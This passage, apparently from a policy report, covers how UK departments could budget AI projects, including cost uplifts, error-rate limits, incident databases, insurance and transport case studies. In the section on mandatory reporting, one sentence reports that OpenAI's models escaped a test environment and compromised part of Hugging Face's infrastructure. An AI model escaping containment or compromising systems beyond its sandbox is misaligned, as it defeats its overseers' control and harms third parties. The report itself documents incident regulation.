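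Nobody appears to have measured how long procurement, approval or data cleaning takes for similar AI projects in different years. It is reasonable to assume that these times are stable, but even slow-moving fields can improve. In construction, overruns on public projects fell sharply in the early 1990s.

A change in cost does not by itself make a past forecast error obsolete. Suppose a piece of software was estimated at £1 million and cost £1.3 million. If AI cuts both figures by three-quarters, the overrun is still 30%. The old record is misleading only if teams have become better or worse at forecasting, or if the mix of work has changed.

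The mix matters a great deal when one part becomes cheap. Let half of the assistant's £4 million build be programming, which overruns by 20%, and the other half be data work, procurement and approvals, which overrun by 80%:

| | Programming | Everything else | Total estimate | Total overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £2.0m, +20% | £2.0m, +80% | £4.0m | £2.0m (50%) |
| After programming costs fall by 75% | £0.5m, +20% | £2.0m, +80% | £2.5m | £1.7m (68%) |

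The project now costs less and its overrun is smaller in pounds, but the right uplift has risen from 50% to 68%. A department that still used 50% would allow £1.25 million for an overrun of £1.7 million, even though forecasting had not got worse.

### Keeping old records useful

Analysts can deal with ageing records in at least four ways. They can calculate a separate uplift for each budget line, give recent projects more weight, convert old costs to current prices, or discard records after a fixed period. All four reduce the amount of usable evidence.

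To compare them, suppose departments have pooled 40 AI projects, ten from each of the last four years, and only 15 of the 40 recorded the cost of model use separately from other costs. Suppose also that the overruns have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average.

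| Method | Records left, or their equivalent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all records and treat them equally | 40 | 7.9 points |
| Separate uplift for model use | 15 | 12.9 points |
| Convert old model bills to current prices | 15 | 12.9 points |
| Halve a record's weight for each year of age | 26 | 9.7 points |
| Discard records after two years | 20 | 11.2 points |
| Discard records after one year | 10 | 15.8 points |

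The equivalent number for the weighted records is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. With ten projects at each of the weights 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, this is 18.75² ÷ 13.28, or about 26.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how fast the average overrun is changing. If it changes by the same number of points every year, older records pull the result away from the current average, and the analyst can compare that error with the larger standard error of a smaller sample. In this example, keeping all the records gives the smallest total error when the average changes by less than about 4 points a year. Halving the weights is best from about 4 to 10 points, discarding records after two years from about 10 to 22, and discarding them after one year above that.

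Those construction overruns fell by about 6 points a year, which would favour weighting. The earlier comparison of METR's two trials suggests that the developers' forecast error may have shrunk by about 37 points in roughly a year, which would favour keeping only the newest records. The thresholds are too precise for real IT projects, where extreme overruns make any standard error unreliable. When overruns are more extreme, discarding records reduces accuracy more than the table shows, so an analyst should be more reluctant to discard them.

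Converting old bills to current prices looks attractive because it seems to preserve every record that has a separate model bill. It is standard practice for ordinary costs. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* used each country's GDP deflator, a measure of general inflation, to put estimates and outturns in the same year's prices. For AI, the result depends almost entirely on the index:

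| Index applied to a two-year-old model bill of £400,000 | Bill in today's prices |
|---|---|
| General inflation at 2% a year | £416,000 |
| Zhu's slowest rate (a fall of 29% a year) | £203,000 |
| Zhu's fastest rate (a fall of 59% a year) | £67,000 |
| Roodman and Bye's 13-fold annual fall | £2,400 |

Zhu's two rates come from the same prices. They differ in how the analysis handles errors in measuring ability, and in whether it leaves out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. An uplift should not depend on these choices. A department that recorded its planned and actual volumes can calculate the usage ratio without a price index.

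Separate uplifts for each budget line are the best of the four methods, even though the sample is small at first. They take account of how quickly records of each kind of cost go out of date. An analyst could discard model prices after a year, give more weight to recent programming figures, and keep procurement and approval records for much longer. The example loses 25 records because of poor record-keeping, which departments can correct in future projects, whereas records lost to an expiry date cannot be recovered.

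A single expiry date for all records would also remove the records of ordinary IT projects, which departments need while AI records are scarce. The cost records in the 2020 study end in 2017, so even a five-year limit would exclude all 5,303. That would be a mistake when estimating the work of connecting to old systems, because those projects may still be informative about it.

A record's expiry period has to start when the outturn is known rather than when the team made its estimate. The assistant takes 18 months to build and then runs for three years, so its full running costs will be known four and a half years after approval. Under a two-year limit counted from the estimate, the record would expire before it was complete. Departments could submit running costs at the end of each year of operation, with that year's price and usage ratios, without waiting for the full three years. The first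 figures would arrive after two and a half years, and later ones would show whether usage kept growing.

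## Budgeting for AI errors, incidents and human checking

An uplift based on past overruns does not cover the cost of wrong decisions that result from the case-reading assistant's summaries. The department has to budget for that cost separately, even if it forecasts the assistant's build and running costs exactly.

### What one bad summary costs

The department can price such an error using HM Treasury's three costs of risk (impact, correction and prevention). The figures below are invented and use an assumed cost of £30 an hour for a caseworker's time.

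| Item | Kind of cost | Cost per serious error |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's hardship and time spent appealing | Impact | £200 |
| Reopening the claim and deciding it again (6 hours) | Correction | £180 |
| Searching for similar errors (4 hours) | Correction | £120 |
| Total | | £500 |

The table has no row for prevention because the department pays to check every summary, whether or not it contains an error. The table also omits the benefit withheld from the claimant. HM Treasury treats social security payments as transfers, which do not in themselves make society richer or poorer, and the department owed the money anyway. The department's budget covers £300 of the £500, so the financial case includes £300 and the economic case includes the full £500.

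The Home Office has piloted a very similar tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, which uses AI to summarise interview transcripts for the officials who decide asylum claims (Home Office, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025). Technical specialists reviewed every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Of the officials who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32% (*Asylum*, 2026).

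In that pilot, the specialists' review was a prevention cost, and sending the rejected cases back through the ordinary process was a correction cost. The impact cost would come from a wrong asylum decision. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, warns that errors from such tools could add to court backlogs. HM Treasury tells officials to count costs to other public bodies, so the £500 should rise if many of the department's errors would reach a tribunal.

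### Expected loss when tests find no errors

The usual forecast of what errors will cost is:

expected loss = number of uses × error rate × cost per error

If the assistant handles 200,000 cases a year, makes a serious error in 0.1% of them, and each serious error costs £500, the expected loss is 200,000 × 0.001 × £500 = £100,000 a year. Any of the three numbers can be too low. With 250,000 cases, an error rate of 0.2% and a cost of £600 per error, the loss is £300,000, which is 200% more than forecast. If other departments had underestimated their losses by similar proportions, an uplift of 200% would be a reasonable correction.

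A percentage uplift doesn't work when the tests find no serious errors. If the department runs the assistant on 3,000 closed cases and finds none, the measured error rate is zero, so the expected loss is £0 and a 200% uplift leaves it at £0. The team could assume a small error rate instead, such as one in 10,000, which would give £10,000 before the uplift and £30,000 after it, but the result would depend entirely on the assumed rate.

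A test with no errors limits how high the true error rate can plausibly be. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 error-free cases would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact 95% upper limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) for *n* error-free cases. Medical researchers use a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

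| Test cases with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors in 200,000 cases | Annual loss at £500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | up to 2,000 | up to £1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | up to 200 | up to £100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | up to 20 | up to £10,000 |

So the trial on "a few hundred" closed cases, which got the department a lower uplift on its build cost, can't rule out annual losses as large as the assistant's whole running cost. On the earlier figures, the proposal is worth £1.5 million over three years after the optimism-bias adjustment to its build cost, so losses of £500,000 a year would cancel its value. The department needs about 600 clean cases to rule out losses of that size with 95% confidence.

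The upper limit is a poor central estimate because the true rate is probably lower. HM Treasury asks for both a central estimate and a range. One convention, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the test results. That gives an error rate of one in 3,002 and a loss of about £33,000 a year, within a range from zero to £100,000. The rule makes the debatable assumption that every possible error rate was equally likely before the test, but it produces a number the department can budget for.

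*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also says researchers who find no harm should ask how thoroughly they looked. If the department's testers notice only half of serious errors, the upper limit doubles to £200,000, but no formula can correct for test cases that were easier than real ones.

A zero estimate also causes a problem for the track record, because the optimism-bias formula divides by the estimate. An assistant that passed its tests and then made 400 serious errors would have no percentage overrun, so an analyst would have to leave it out of the average, even though other departments would badly need to know about it. Departments should instead record errors per 1,000 cases in testing and in use, and average the difference between the two.

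### Incident databases

A department without its own error rate cannot get one from the AI Incident Database or the OECD's similar monitor, because they count failures but not uses. Without the number of uses, the department can't tell whether forty bad summaries came from 1,000 uses, which would be alarming, or from a billion, which would be negligible. The AI Incident Database is crowdsourced and held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The OECD bases its monitor on news reports.

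In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated both counts for one kind of harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support about it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
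| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The risk per conversation fell by over two-fifths, but someone who saw only the middle row would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. The estimates are rough, because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. OpenAI also measured the responses on "challenging" conversations, so both percentages are probably too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use did not, and a 10% probability that harm per use rose and use did not fall.

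The databases' figures for the same harm were very different. Matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 to 77. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Reporting effort also distorts the trend. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database relies almost exclusively on English-language media, and that one prolific volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident. One such volunteer stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing distortions. Growing public interest in AI increases reporting as use grows, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

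Analysts can partly correct for this. The public-health paper's model estimates reporting delays and uses Google search data to allow for changes in attention. Drug safety specialists are more cautious. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against calculating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports, and favours the rule of three.

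The databases don't give the cost per error either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US financial regulator. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the study could not establish whether the incident had cost nothing or had a cost that the company did not disclose. A department can still use the databases to decide which kinds of failure to test for.

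### Mandatory reporting

Compulsory incident reports could be more complete, but few reporting duties are in force. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page gave August 2026 as the start date. Amendments have since delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among those duties.

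Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. The number of incidents is also uncertain, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there were.

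California's reporting law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of leading AI developers and to extreme events. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with compulsory AI-specific reporting as of May 2026. They also note that neither the EU nor these states require the reports to be made public. A British department therefore can't expect an official error rate for tools like the assistant soon.

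### The cost of human checking

If 23 minutes is a 32% saving, Home Office staff normally took about 72 minutes to review a transcript and took 49 with a summary. The saving does not appear to include the time specialists spent checking the summaries first. Because 9% of summaries went unused, the average saving was about 21 minutes for each summary produced. If checking a summary took specialists longer than that on average, the tool used more staff time than it saved. Twenty-one minutes is little time for anyone who has to read the transcript to check the summary.

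Open Rights Group says that no research shows a productivity gain in this setting, which is too strong, since the pilot found faster reviews than in a comparison group. It also says that the need for verification increases workload, which is a fair objection to using the 23 minutes as a net saving. When an MP asked how the Home Office would keep bad summaries from caseworkers, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, replied that the tool follows a "Human in the Loop" principle and cannot decide claims. If that means caseworkers do the checking in a full rollout, they will spend some of the 23 minutes on it.

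Each minute spent checking one of the assistant's cases costs 50p, which comes to £100,000 a year across all cases. That is as much as the highest plausible loss from errors once 3,000 tests have found none. Five minutes of checking per case would cost £1.5 million over three years and use up the proposal's entire net value.

On cost alone, a five-minute check is worthwhile only if it catches at least one £500 error in every 200 cases. At an error rate of one in 1,000, it would cost more than it saved. But if the assistant produced faulty summaries as often as the Home Office's tool, and one in ten of them would have led to a £500 error, checks that caught every error would cover their cost at up to nine minutes each. The department may decide to check more, because claimants are entitled to a correct decision regardless of cost.

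Checking a sample is much cheaper. Carefully checking 3,000 cases a year, at 20 minutes each, would cost £30,000 and would measure the error rate in use. No public body appears to have published error rates from both testing and use for the same AI tool. The Home Office pilot couldn't measure an ordinary rate in use, because specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad. There are good reasons to expect error rates in testing and use to differ. Mengesha and colleagues note that chatbots can become less reliable over long conversations, so testing only short ones would miss some failures. By the same reasoning, the assistant's tests should include the department's longest files.

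### Rare and very large losses

The expected-loss formula treats errors as separate events, but one fault can affect thousands of cases. Suppose the supplier changes the model, and the new version leaves the last page of some scanned letters out of the summary. The fault affects 4% of cases and nobody notices for three months, during which the assistant handles 50,000 cases. The department can't tell which ones are affected, so it rechecks all 50,000. This takes two hours per case and costs £3 million. It finds 2,000 wrong decisions, which add £760,000 at £380 each (the earlier £500 minus the cost of the search). The total is about £3.8 million.

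If this has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is £38,000. The 90th percentile (P90) loss is zero, because the fault doesn't occur in 99 years out of 100. HM Treasury warns that P90 and confidence intervals often fail to capture tail risks, which are rare outcomes with extreme costs. It suggests scenario analysis, in which officials work out whether a proposal would still be worthwhile in several plausible futures. For the assistant, the scenario in which the fault occurs costs more than twice the proposal's net value.

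A scenario also shows where prevention would help most. If the department spreads its sample of 3,000 cases evenly over the year, it has about a 99% chance of checking at least one affected case within two weeks of the change. If the checkers recognise the fault and suspend the assistant, the loss falls from £3.8 million to about £0.6 million, whereas a larger budget would not reduce it.

The department should not close the record too early. ORX, an association that pools data on losses at banks, reports in *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* (2026) that significant losses can keep growing for years after the first report. Appeals and compensation claims could add to the cost of an AI failure for just as long.

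### How insurers treat AI risks

Government normally insures itself, so the department would not buy a policy for the assistant. Insurers' prices would still be useful evidence, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates claims. So far, insurers have put more effort into deciding whether to cover AI than into pricing it.

Many existing insurance policies may cover AI losses because they don't mention AI. *Trade Bodies Warn Of Impact Of 'Silent' AI Insurance* (Croucher, 2026) reports that British trade bodies see this as a risk to insurers. In the United States, the insurance data company Verisk has written three standard exclusions for injury or damage arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In July, Verisk did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for some professional and directors'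 policies, which applies to any use or development of AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

Other insurers are selling cover. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a separate policy for businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf.

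The nearest thing to a market percentage comes from a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurers' body, of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, including the UK. Carrier Management (2025) reports that they were willing to pay 10–20% more in total premiums for generative AI cover. This would make a bad uplift because it measures what buyers would pay rather than what failures cost, and is a share of the premiums for all of a company's insurance. The keenest buyers were also heavy AI users or had already had serious incidents, so a price based on average risk would attract customers with above-average losses. The Geneva Association names very large possible losses, high average losses and insurers' limited knowledge of their customers' risks as the main obstacles to cover.

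Lawsuit numbers don't solve the pricing problem. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related cases rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that filing rates reflect how the legal market responds to AI as well as how much harm it does.

A supplier's promise to compensate the department for bad summaries may be worth little if the supplier's insurer has excluded generative AI and the supplier has few assets. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to £1 million, the department would bear at least £2.8 million of the £3.8 million cost in the scenario. The department should ask to see the supplier's insurance policy before signing the contract.

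### Percentages, reserves, limits and scenarios

A percentage uplift suits a cost that has a forecast above zero and occurs often enough for departments to compare forecasts with results. The time people spend checking AI output meets both conditions. If similar teams planned two minutes of checking per case and needed three, a department could add 50% to its own forecast. The other costs of failure need different treatment, at least for now.

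| Budget line | Treatment | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff checking | Percentage, from planned and actual minutes per case | £200,000 a year for two minutes per case, plus the uplift |
| Errors at a rate already measured in use | Percentage, once several departments have records | None yet |
| Serious errors not seen in testing | Reserve, based on the upper limit | Up to £100,000 a year, of which £60,000 is the department's own cost |
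| One fault affecting many cases | Scenario, with a limit on how long a fault can go unnoticed | £3.8 million, or £0.6 million with sampling |
| Losses the supplier cannot or need not pay | Scenario, based on the contract and the supplier's insurance | At least £2.8 million with a £1 million liability limit |

The department would hold the reserve centrally, like its other contingency. It shouldn't set aside the full £3.8 million for an event with a 1% annual chance, but whoever approves the assistant should know that the department could face a bill of that size. Under its *Risk Budgeting and Economic Capital Policy*, HM Treasury already uses estimates of losses in severe scenarios to limit and oversee the investment risk that public financial institutions take.

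The department can reduce the reserve as it gathers more evidence. If a year's sample of 3,000 live cases also contains no serious error, the department can combine it with the 3,000 test cases, as long as the model and the mix of files have stayed much the same. The upper limit falls to one in 2,000, and the reserve to £50,000. If the supplier has replaced the model in the meantime, the earlier cases no longer count and the reserve goes back up.

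## Adopting the uplifts, preventing misuse and testing them

The department can hold its own reserve for the case-reading assistant's errors, but a table of AI uplifts needs records from many departments. Somebody has to collect those records, publish the percentages and keep them up to date. Sponsors will also look for ways to avoid an uplift, because a larger budget makes a project harder to approve. Transport officials have dealt with both problems for more than 20 years.

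### Who would run the table

The Department for Transport has had its own evidence on optimism bias since Flyvbjerg wrote its 2004 guidance, and it has commissioned new data several times. *Optimism Bias Study*, a 2015 analysis of 2,050 rail projects by De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, describes a study the department commissioned in 2008, which covered 245 rail projects. A 2020 study by Oxford Global Projects then enlarged the rail class from 46 projects to 355 and the road class from 172 to 977.

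The Department for Transport sensibly has outside analysts calculate the percentages and academics review them before it publishes them. Under its *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), a project's promoter must supply evidence for the uplift it wants, but the department decides which uplift to use when it makes the funding decision. This work costs little. The department's contract with Oxford Global Projects, probably for the 2020 study, had a fixed price of £64,000 (Department for Transport, 2019).

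Revisions have been slow, however. De Reyck and colleagues finished collecting their rail data in May 2014, and the department published the study in January 2017. A delay of more than two and a half years matters little for railways, but it would make some AI records obsolete. An AI table would need a new edition every year, with the old editions kept so that analysts can see which percentage applied when a project was approved.

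For AI, the Treasury should be responsible for the percentages and the Government Digital Service should collect the records. The digital service already runs "Get approval to spend", the online service for approving digital projects. According to its *Changing how we fund digital work*, that service has covered projects from inception to delivery since April 2026. But the digital service also builds AI tools and encourages departments to use them, so it shouldn't decide how much extra an AI project has to budget. Analysts with no stake in AI adoption should calculate the uplifts, and a second team should have access to the confidential records so it can repeat the calculations.

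The Treasury and the Department for Transport encourage organisations to collect data but do not require them to submit it. The Treasury could add a condition to its *Treasury approvals process for projects and programmes*, which applies to every body covered by the government's rules on managing public money. Each AI project would have to submit its estimate at approval and its outturn within, say, six months of launch. Projects that a department can approve alone would need the same condition in the controls on digital spending. A body that had not submitted its earlier results could lose the right to reduce its next uplift to reflect mitigation.

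### How sponsors get round an uplift

The simplest way to get around an uplift is to lower the base estimate. Suppose a team expects a system to cost £5 million, the uplift is 50%, and ministers will approve no more than £6 million. The uplift would raise the team's estimate to £7.5 million, so the sponsor submits a base estimate of £4 million, which becomes £6 million after the uplift. If the system then costs £7.5 million, it will be recorded as an overrun of 88% on the base estimate.

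This damages the uplift table as well as the project. If analysts calculated the next edition from records like that one, the uplift would rise to 88%, and the next sponsor would have to claim a cost of £3.2 million to stay under the same limit. An honest team with a £5 million estimate would have to ask for £9.4 million.

*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) distinguishes two explanations for low estimates. With optimism bias, planners deceive themselves and believe their own figures. With strategic misrepresentation, they deliberately understate costs to win approval or funding ahead of competing projects. The resulting overruns look the same in a spreadsheet, but the difference matters because an honest team will accept a correction based on other people's results, while a sponsor who is understating costs on purpose will adjust the estimate to offset it.

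Catching deliberate understatement therefore requires checking the base estimate. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point to the Ministry of Defence, which has an independent service to assess its projects' cost estimates. Checking every small AI project this way would be expensive, but the owner of the table could at least look for patterns that are hard to explain by optimism alone, such as estimates that cluster just below an approval limit or a supplier whose initial estimates are always low.

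### The Edinburgh tram

Edinburgh's tram project shows several other ways to shrink an uplift. Its promoters published estimates for the first phase, from the airport to Newhaven, of £484 million in 2005 and £498 million in 2007. The allowance inside those estimates became smaller at almost every step:

| Step | Allowance above the base estimate |
|---|---|
| Treasury upper bound for non-standard civil engineering | 66% |
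| Promoters class the tram as standard civil engineering | 44% |
| 2005: promoters reduce the uplift for claimed mitigation | 24% |
| 2006: promoters replace the uplift with a risk allowance | 12% |
| 2007: final business case | 15% of construction costs |

The promoters called the tram "standard", which put it in a class of three road schemes. They argued that the data for non-standard projects did not reflect 40 years of building light rail in Britain. Better evidence was already available in the Department for Transport's 2004 guidance, which had a class of 46 rail projects with a P80 of 57%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found it strange that planners would assume a tramway was as risky as a road.

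The next cut, to 24%, was based on "progress to varying degrees" in managing 237 identified risks. Nobody could know until construction began whether that management had worked. The promoters also expected their contracts to bring optimism bias close to zero, although procurement accounted for only 2% of it in the Treasury's table for projects of this type. They had never tried the contract arrangement before, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier advise treating a first attempt at anything as an added risk. The same advice applies to a department that claims mitigation because its AI supplier has agreed to a new kind of contract.

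In the final step, the promoters dropped the uplift, arguing that their own risk analysis gave a higher P90 figure than the official method would. Their figure was lower, at £51.6 million for both phases together, compared with the £72.6 million that Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculate the official method required.

The tram eventually overran by 52% in real terms, which is within the 57% that the 2004 rail data gave for the P80 but more than three times the promoters' supposed P90. The comparison with the P80 is rough because Flyvbjerg and Budzier do not state whether the estimate behind the 52% included contingency. But following the official method exactly would have helped very little, since £72.6 million was only about 14% of the base cost. The promoters' arithmetic did less harm than the guidance's assumption that a final business case needed an uplift of just 6% on top of identified risks.

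Outsiders reviewed the project repeatedly. The engineering firm Arup questioned how the promoters had averaged their mitigation factors, and the government agency Transport Scotland thought the 12% looked optimistic, but neither objection changed the outcome. Flyvbjerg and Budzier mostly describe honest optimism, and conclude that the risk team did not fully understand optimism bias. They warn that expert reviewers are optimistic too, so the reliability of a review depends on the evidence behind it.

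A limit on reductions would have been more effective than another review. The Department for Transport now normally expects promoters to have evidence before they use an uplift below the one for the next business case stage. Without that evidence, the assistant's team could reduce its allowance only from 50% to 42%, or from £2 million to £1.68 million, whereas the Treasury's upper and lower bounds for equipment are £8 million and £400,000.

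### High Speed 2 and the spending of allowances

High Speed 2, the new railway from London to Birmingham, did not use percentage uplifts. The Department for Transport explains in its note on the 2015 rail study that the project instead used past costs and detailed risk registers in a quantified risk assessment.

The results were poor. In 2013 the government budgeted £21.4 billion for HS2's first phase, in 2011 prices. In the full business case of April 2020, the budget was £44.6 billion in 2019 prices, and general inflation explains only about £3 billion of the increase. In early 2024 HS2 Ltd, the company building the line, expected to spend £49 billion to £57 billion in the same 2019 prices, 10% to 28% above the 2020 budget, which already included contingency.

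This doesn't prove that percentages would have worked better. Adding the Treasury's 66% to the whole 2013 budget would have given about £40 billion in 2019 prices, still less than the 2020 figure. Changes to the route and design also added cost, and an uplift can cover only as much change as past projects normally had. De Reyck and colleagues, in their review of the 2020 study, warn against using scope changes as an excuse for overruns. They would send a project whose scope had grown significantly back for approval with a new base estimate.

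De Reyck and colleagues recommend keeping uplifts out of project budgets because a team may spend a generous allowance whether or not it needs to. They would use the uplift to check that a proposal is still worthwhile at the higher cost, and hold the contingency for a whole portfolio. The Department for Transport likewise restricts uplifts to the economic case.

Central control can also inflate budgets. According to the Department for Transport's summary of a 2013 report by the Infrastructure Risk Group, a body of risk managers from large infrastructure organisations, a difficult process for releasing funds encouraged teams to ask for excessive contingencies. If the assistant's manager needs three months to obtain £100,000 for cleaning up files, the next manager will probably hide £100,000 in the base estimate. The department should set a deadline of a week or two for deciding small requests.

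### Do uplifts make forecasts better?

The best British evidence comes from a 2015 rail study by De Reyck and colleagues. Network Rail, which owns and runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, typically raised its estimates by 60% at the first stage of a project and 40% at the second. Final costs exceeded these raised forecasts by an average of 3% and 17%. The study recommended a 64% uplift for estimates at those stages that included no allowance, so Network Rail's allowances removed most of the error. Across all stages, the Department for Transport puts the average escalation at 7% after including uplifts and contingencies.

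That is encouraging, but the evidence has three weaknesses. There was no comparison group of similar projects without uplifts. Teams may also have spent the extra money because they had it, which would make a forecast look accurate when it had raised the cost. The sample also left out the large improvement schemes that Network Rail was building at the time, because they were unfinished. Troubled projects take longer to finish, so a sample of completed projects tends to make forecasts look more accurate than they are.

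*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* reviews research from other countries and industries. Most of it favours reference class forecasting, though not always over every rival:

| Research | Projects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) | 56 construction projects | More accurate than simulation or tracking of progress |
| Bayram and Al-Jabouri (2016) | 420 buildings in Turkey | Better cost forecasts, especially early on |
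| Liu and Napier (2009) | 11 water projects in Sydney, compared with 30 others | Average error of −3.5%, against +5.2% with conventional estimates |
| Allaheim and colleagues (2015) | Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia | A model based on causes of overruns did better |
| Bordley (2014) | 8 car manufacturing plans | Combining it with a detailed model beat either alone |

The Sydney projects combined past data with a separate estimate for each component, so we can't tell from them how much the past data contributed. Batselier and Vanhoucke got their best results from the narrowest class, projects by the same company, and found that the method beat the others only when the class was similar enough and large enough. Departments will not have an AI class like that for years. None of the five covers IT. Oxford Global Projects, which wrote the review, also has an interest in the method's success.

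Publishing an uplift does not guarantee that anyone uses it well. Eleven years after the Treasury's percentages appeared, the National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) reported that over-optimism was still undermining value for money. It listed project complexity and how far an organisation's culture encourages challenge among the contributing factors.

The evidence supports using an uplift for an early estimate, but it is much weaker on whether a particular percentage is right. De Reyck and colleagues asked for a comparison of past uplifts with later outcomes, and no such comparison appears to be public. So after two decades, nobody can show from public data that four in five transport projects stay within the P80.

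### Objections from actuaries and academics

The UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries wants the use of optimism-bias uplifts reviewed. According to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017), the institute told the National Infrastructure Commission that "massive contingency allowances" distort comparisons between projects.

Fixed uplifts can distort the choice between an AI system and an alternative. Suppose a department could shorten its queues either with a £4 million AI system or by refurbishing an office for £4 million. With the Treasury's upper-bound uplifts, the AI system costs £12 million and the refurbishment £4.96 million. If AI systems overrun by 50% on average, the uplift overstates the system's expected cost by £6 million, and the department might wrongly reject it. But leaving out uplifts would also distort the comparison, because the two options would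 appear to cost the same when the AI system's expected cost is about £1 million higher. The objection therefore applies much more to inaccurate percentages than to the use of percentages at all.

The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), by a panel that examined the department's appraisal methods, makes a similar complaint. The panel thought the methods for valuing benefits were sound but that costs received too little attention. It had heard of projects whose cost estimates used extremely outdated information, and it warned that inaccurate costs could undermine the credibility of the whole appraisal. It called for deeper investigation of costs, more rigorous challenge and more evidence on why outcomes differ from estimates. It considered optimism-bias estimates "of little value" unless they differentiate accurately between projects.

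For AI, this would favour different uplifts for a bought licence and a system connected to old software. But if officials can adjust the percentage for every detail of a project, they will find reasons why theirs is safer than average, as the tram's promoters did, and uplifts were meant to prevent that. The uplift should therefore vary only with features that have predicted overruns in past records. A set of 20 AI records may be enough to identify only one such feature, or none.

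De Reyck and colleagues expect machine learning on individual tasks and work packages to predict overruns better than a single percentage for the whole project. They accept that this needs detailed plans, which leaves reference classes as the first choice for early estimates. An outline business case for an AI system rarely has such plans, so it will have to use a percentage for now.

### Ranges, itemised risks and staged funding

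A department could publish a range instead of a single figure. For the assistant's build, the 2020 study's median and P80 for IT give a range of £4 million to £6.4 million. This shows the uncertainty better than a single budget of £6 million, but it also makes it easier for a sponsor to justify planning on £4 million. A range is safe only if the rules state which figure to use for each decision, such as the mean for value for money and the P80 for affordability.

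Itemised risk assessment starts from the project's own problems. Officials list the risks, estimate the probability and cost of each, and add up the results. An early version for the assistant might look like this:

| Risk | Probability | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old files need converting | 40% | £1.0m | £0.40m |
| Supplier replaces the model during the build | 50% | £0.5m | £0.25m |
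| Caseworkers ask for changes late | 50% | £0.5m | £0.25m |
| Security approval takes six months longer | 30% | £0.6m | £0.18m |
| Total | | £2.6m | £1.08m |

The expected cost of the four listed risks is 27% of the £4 million estimate, compared with the Department for Transport's 50% uplift for IT. The £920,000 gap is roughly what past projects spent on problems that this team has not listed or has underestimated. The list also doesn't account for very large overruns. If all four risks happened together, the build would cost £6.6 million, but about 6% of past IT projects cost more than three times their estimates.

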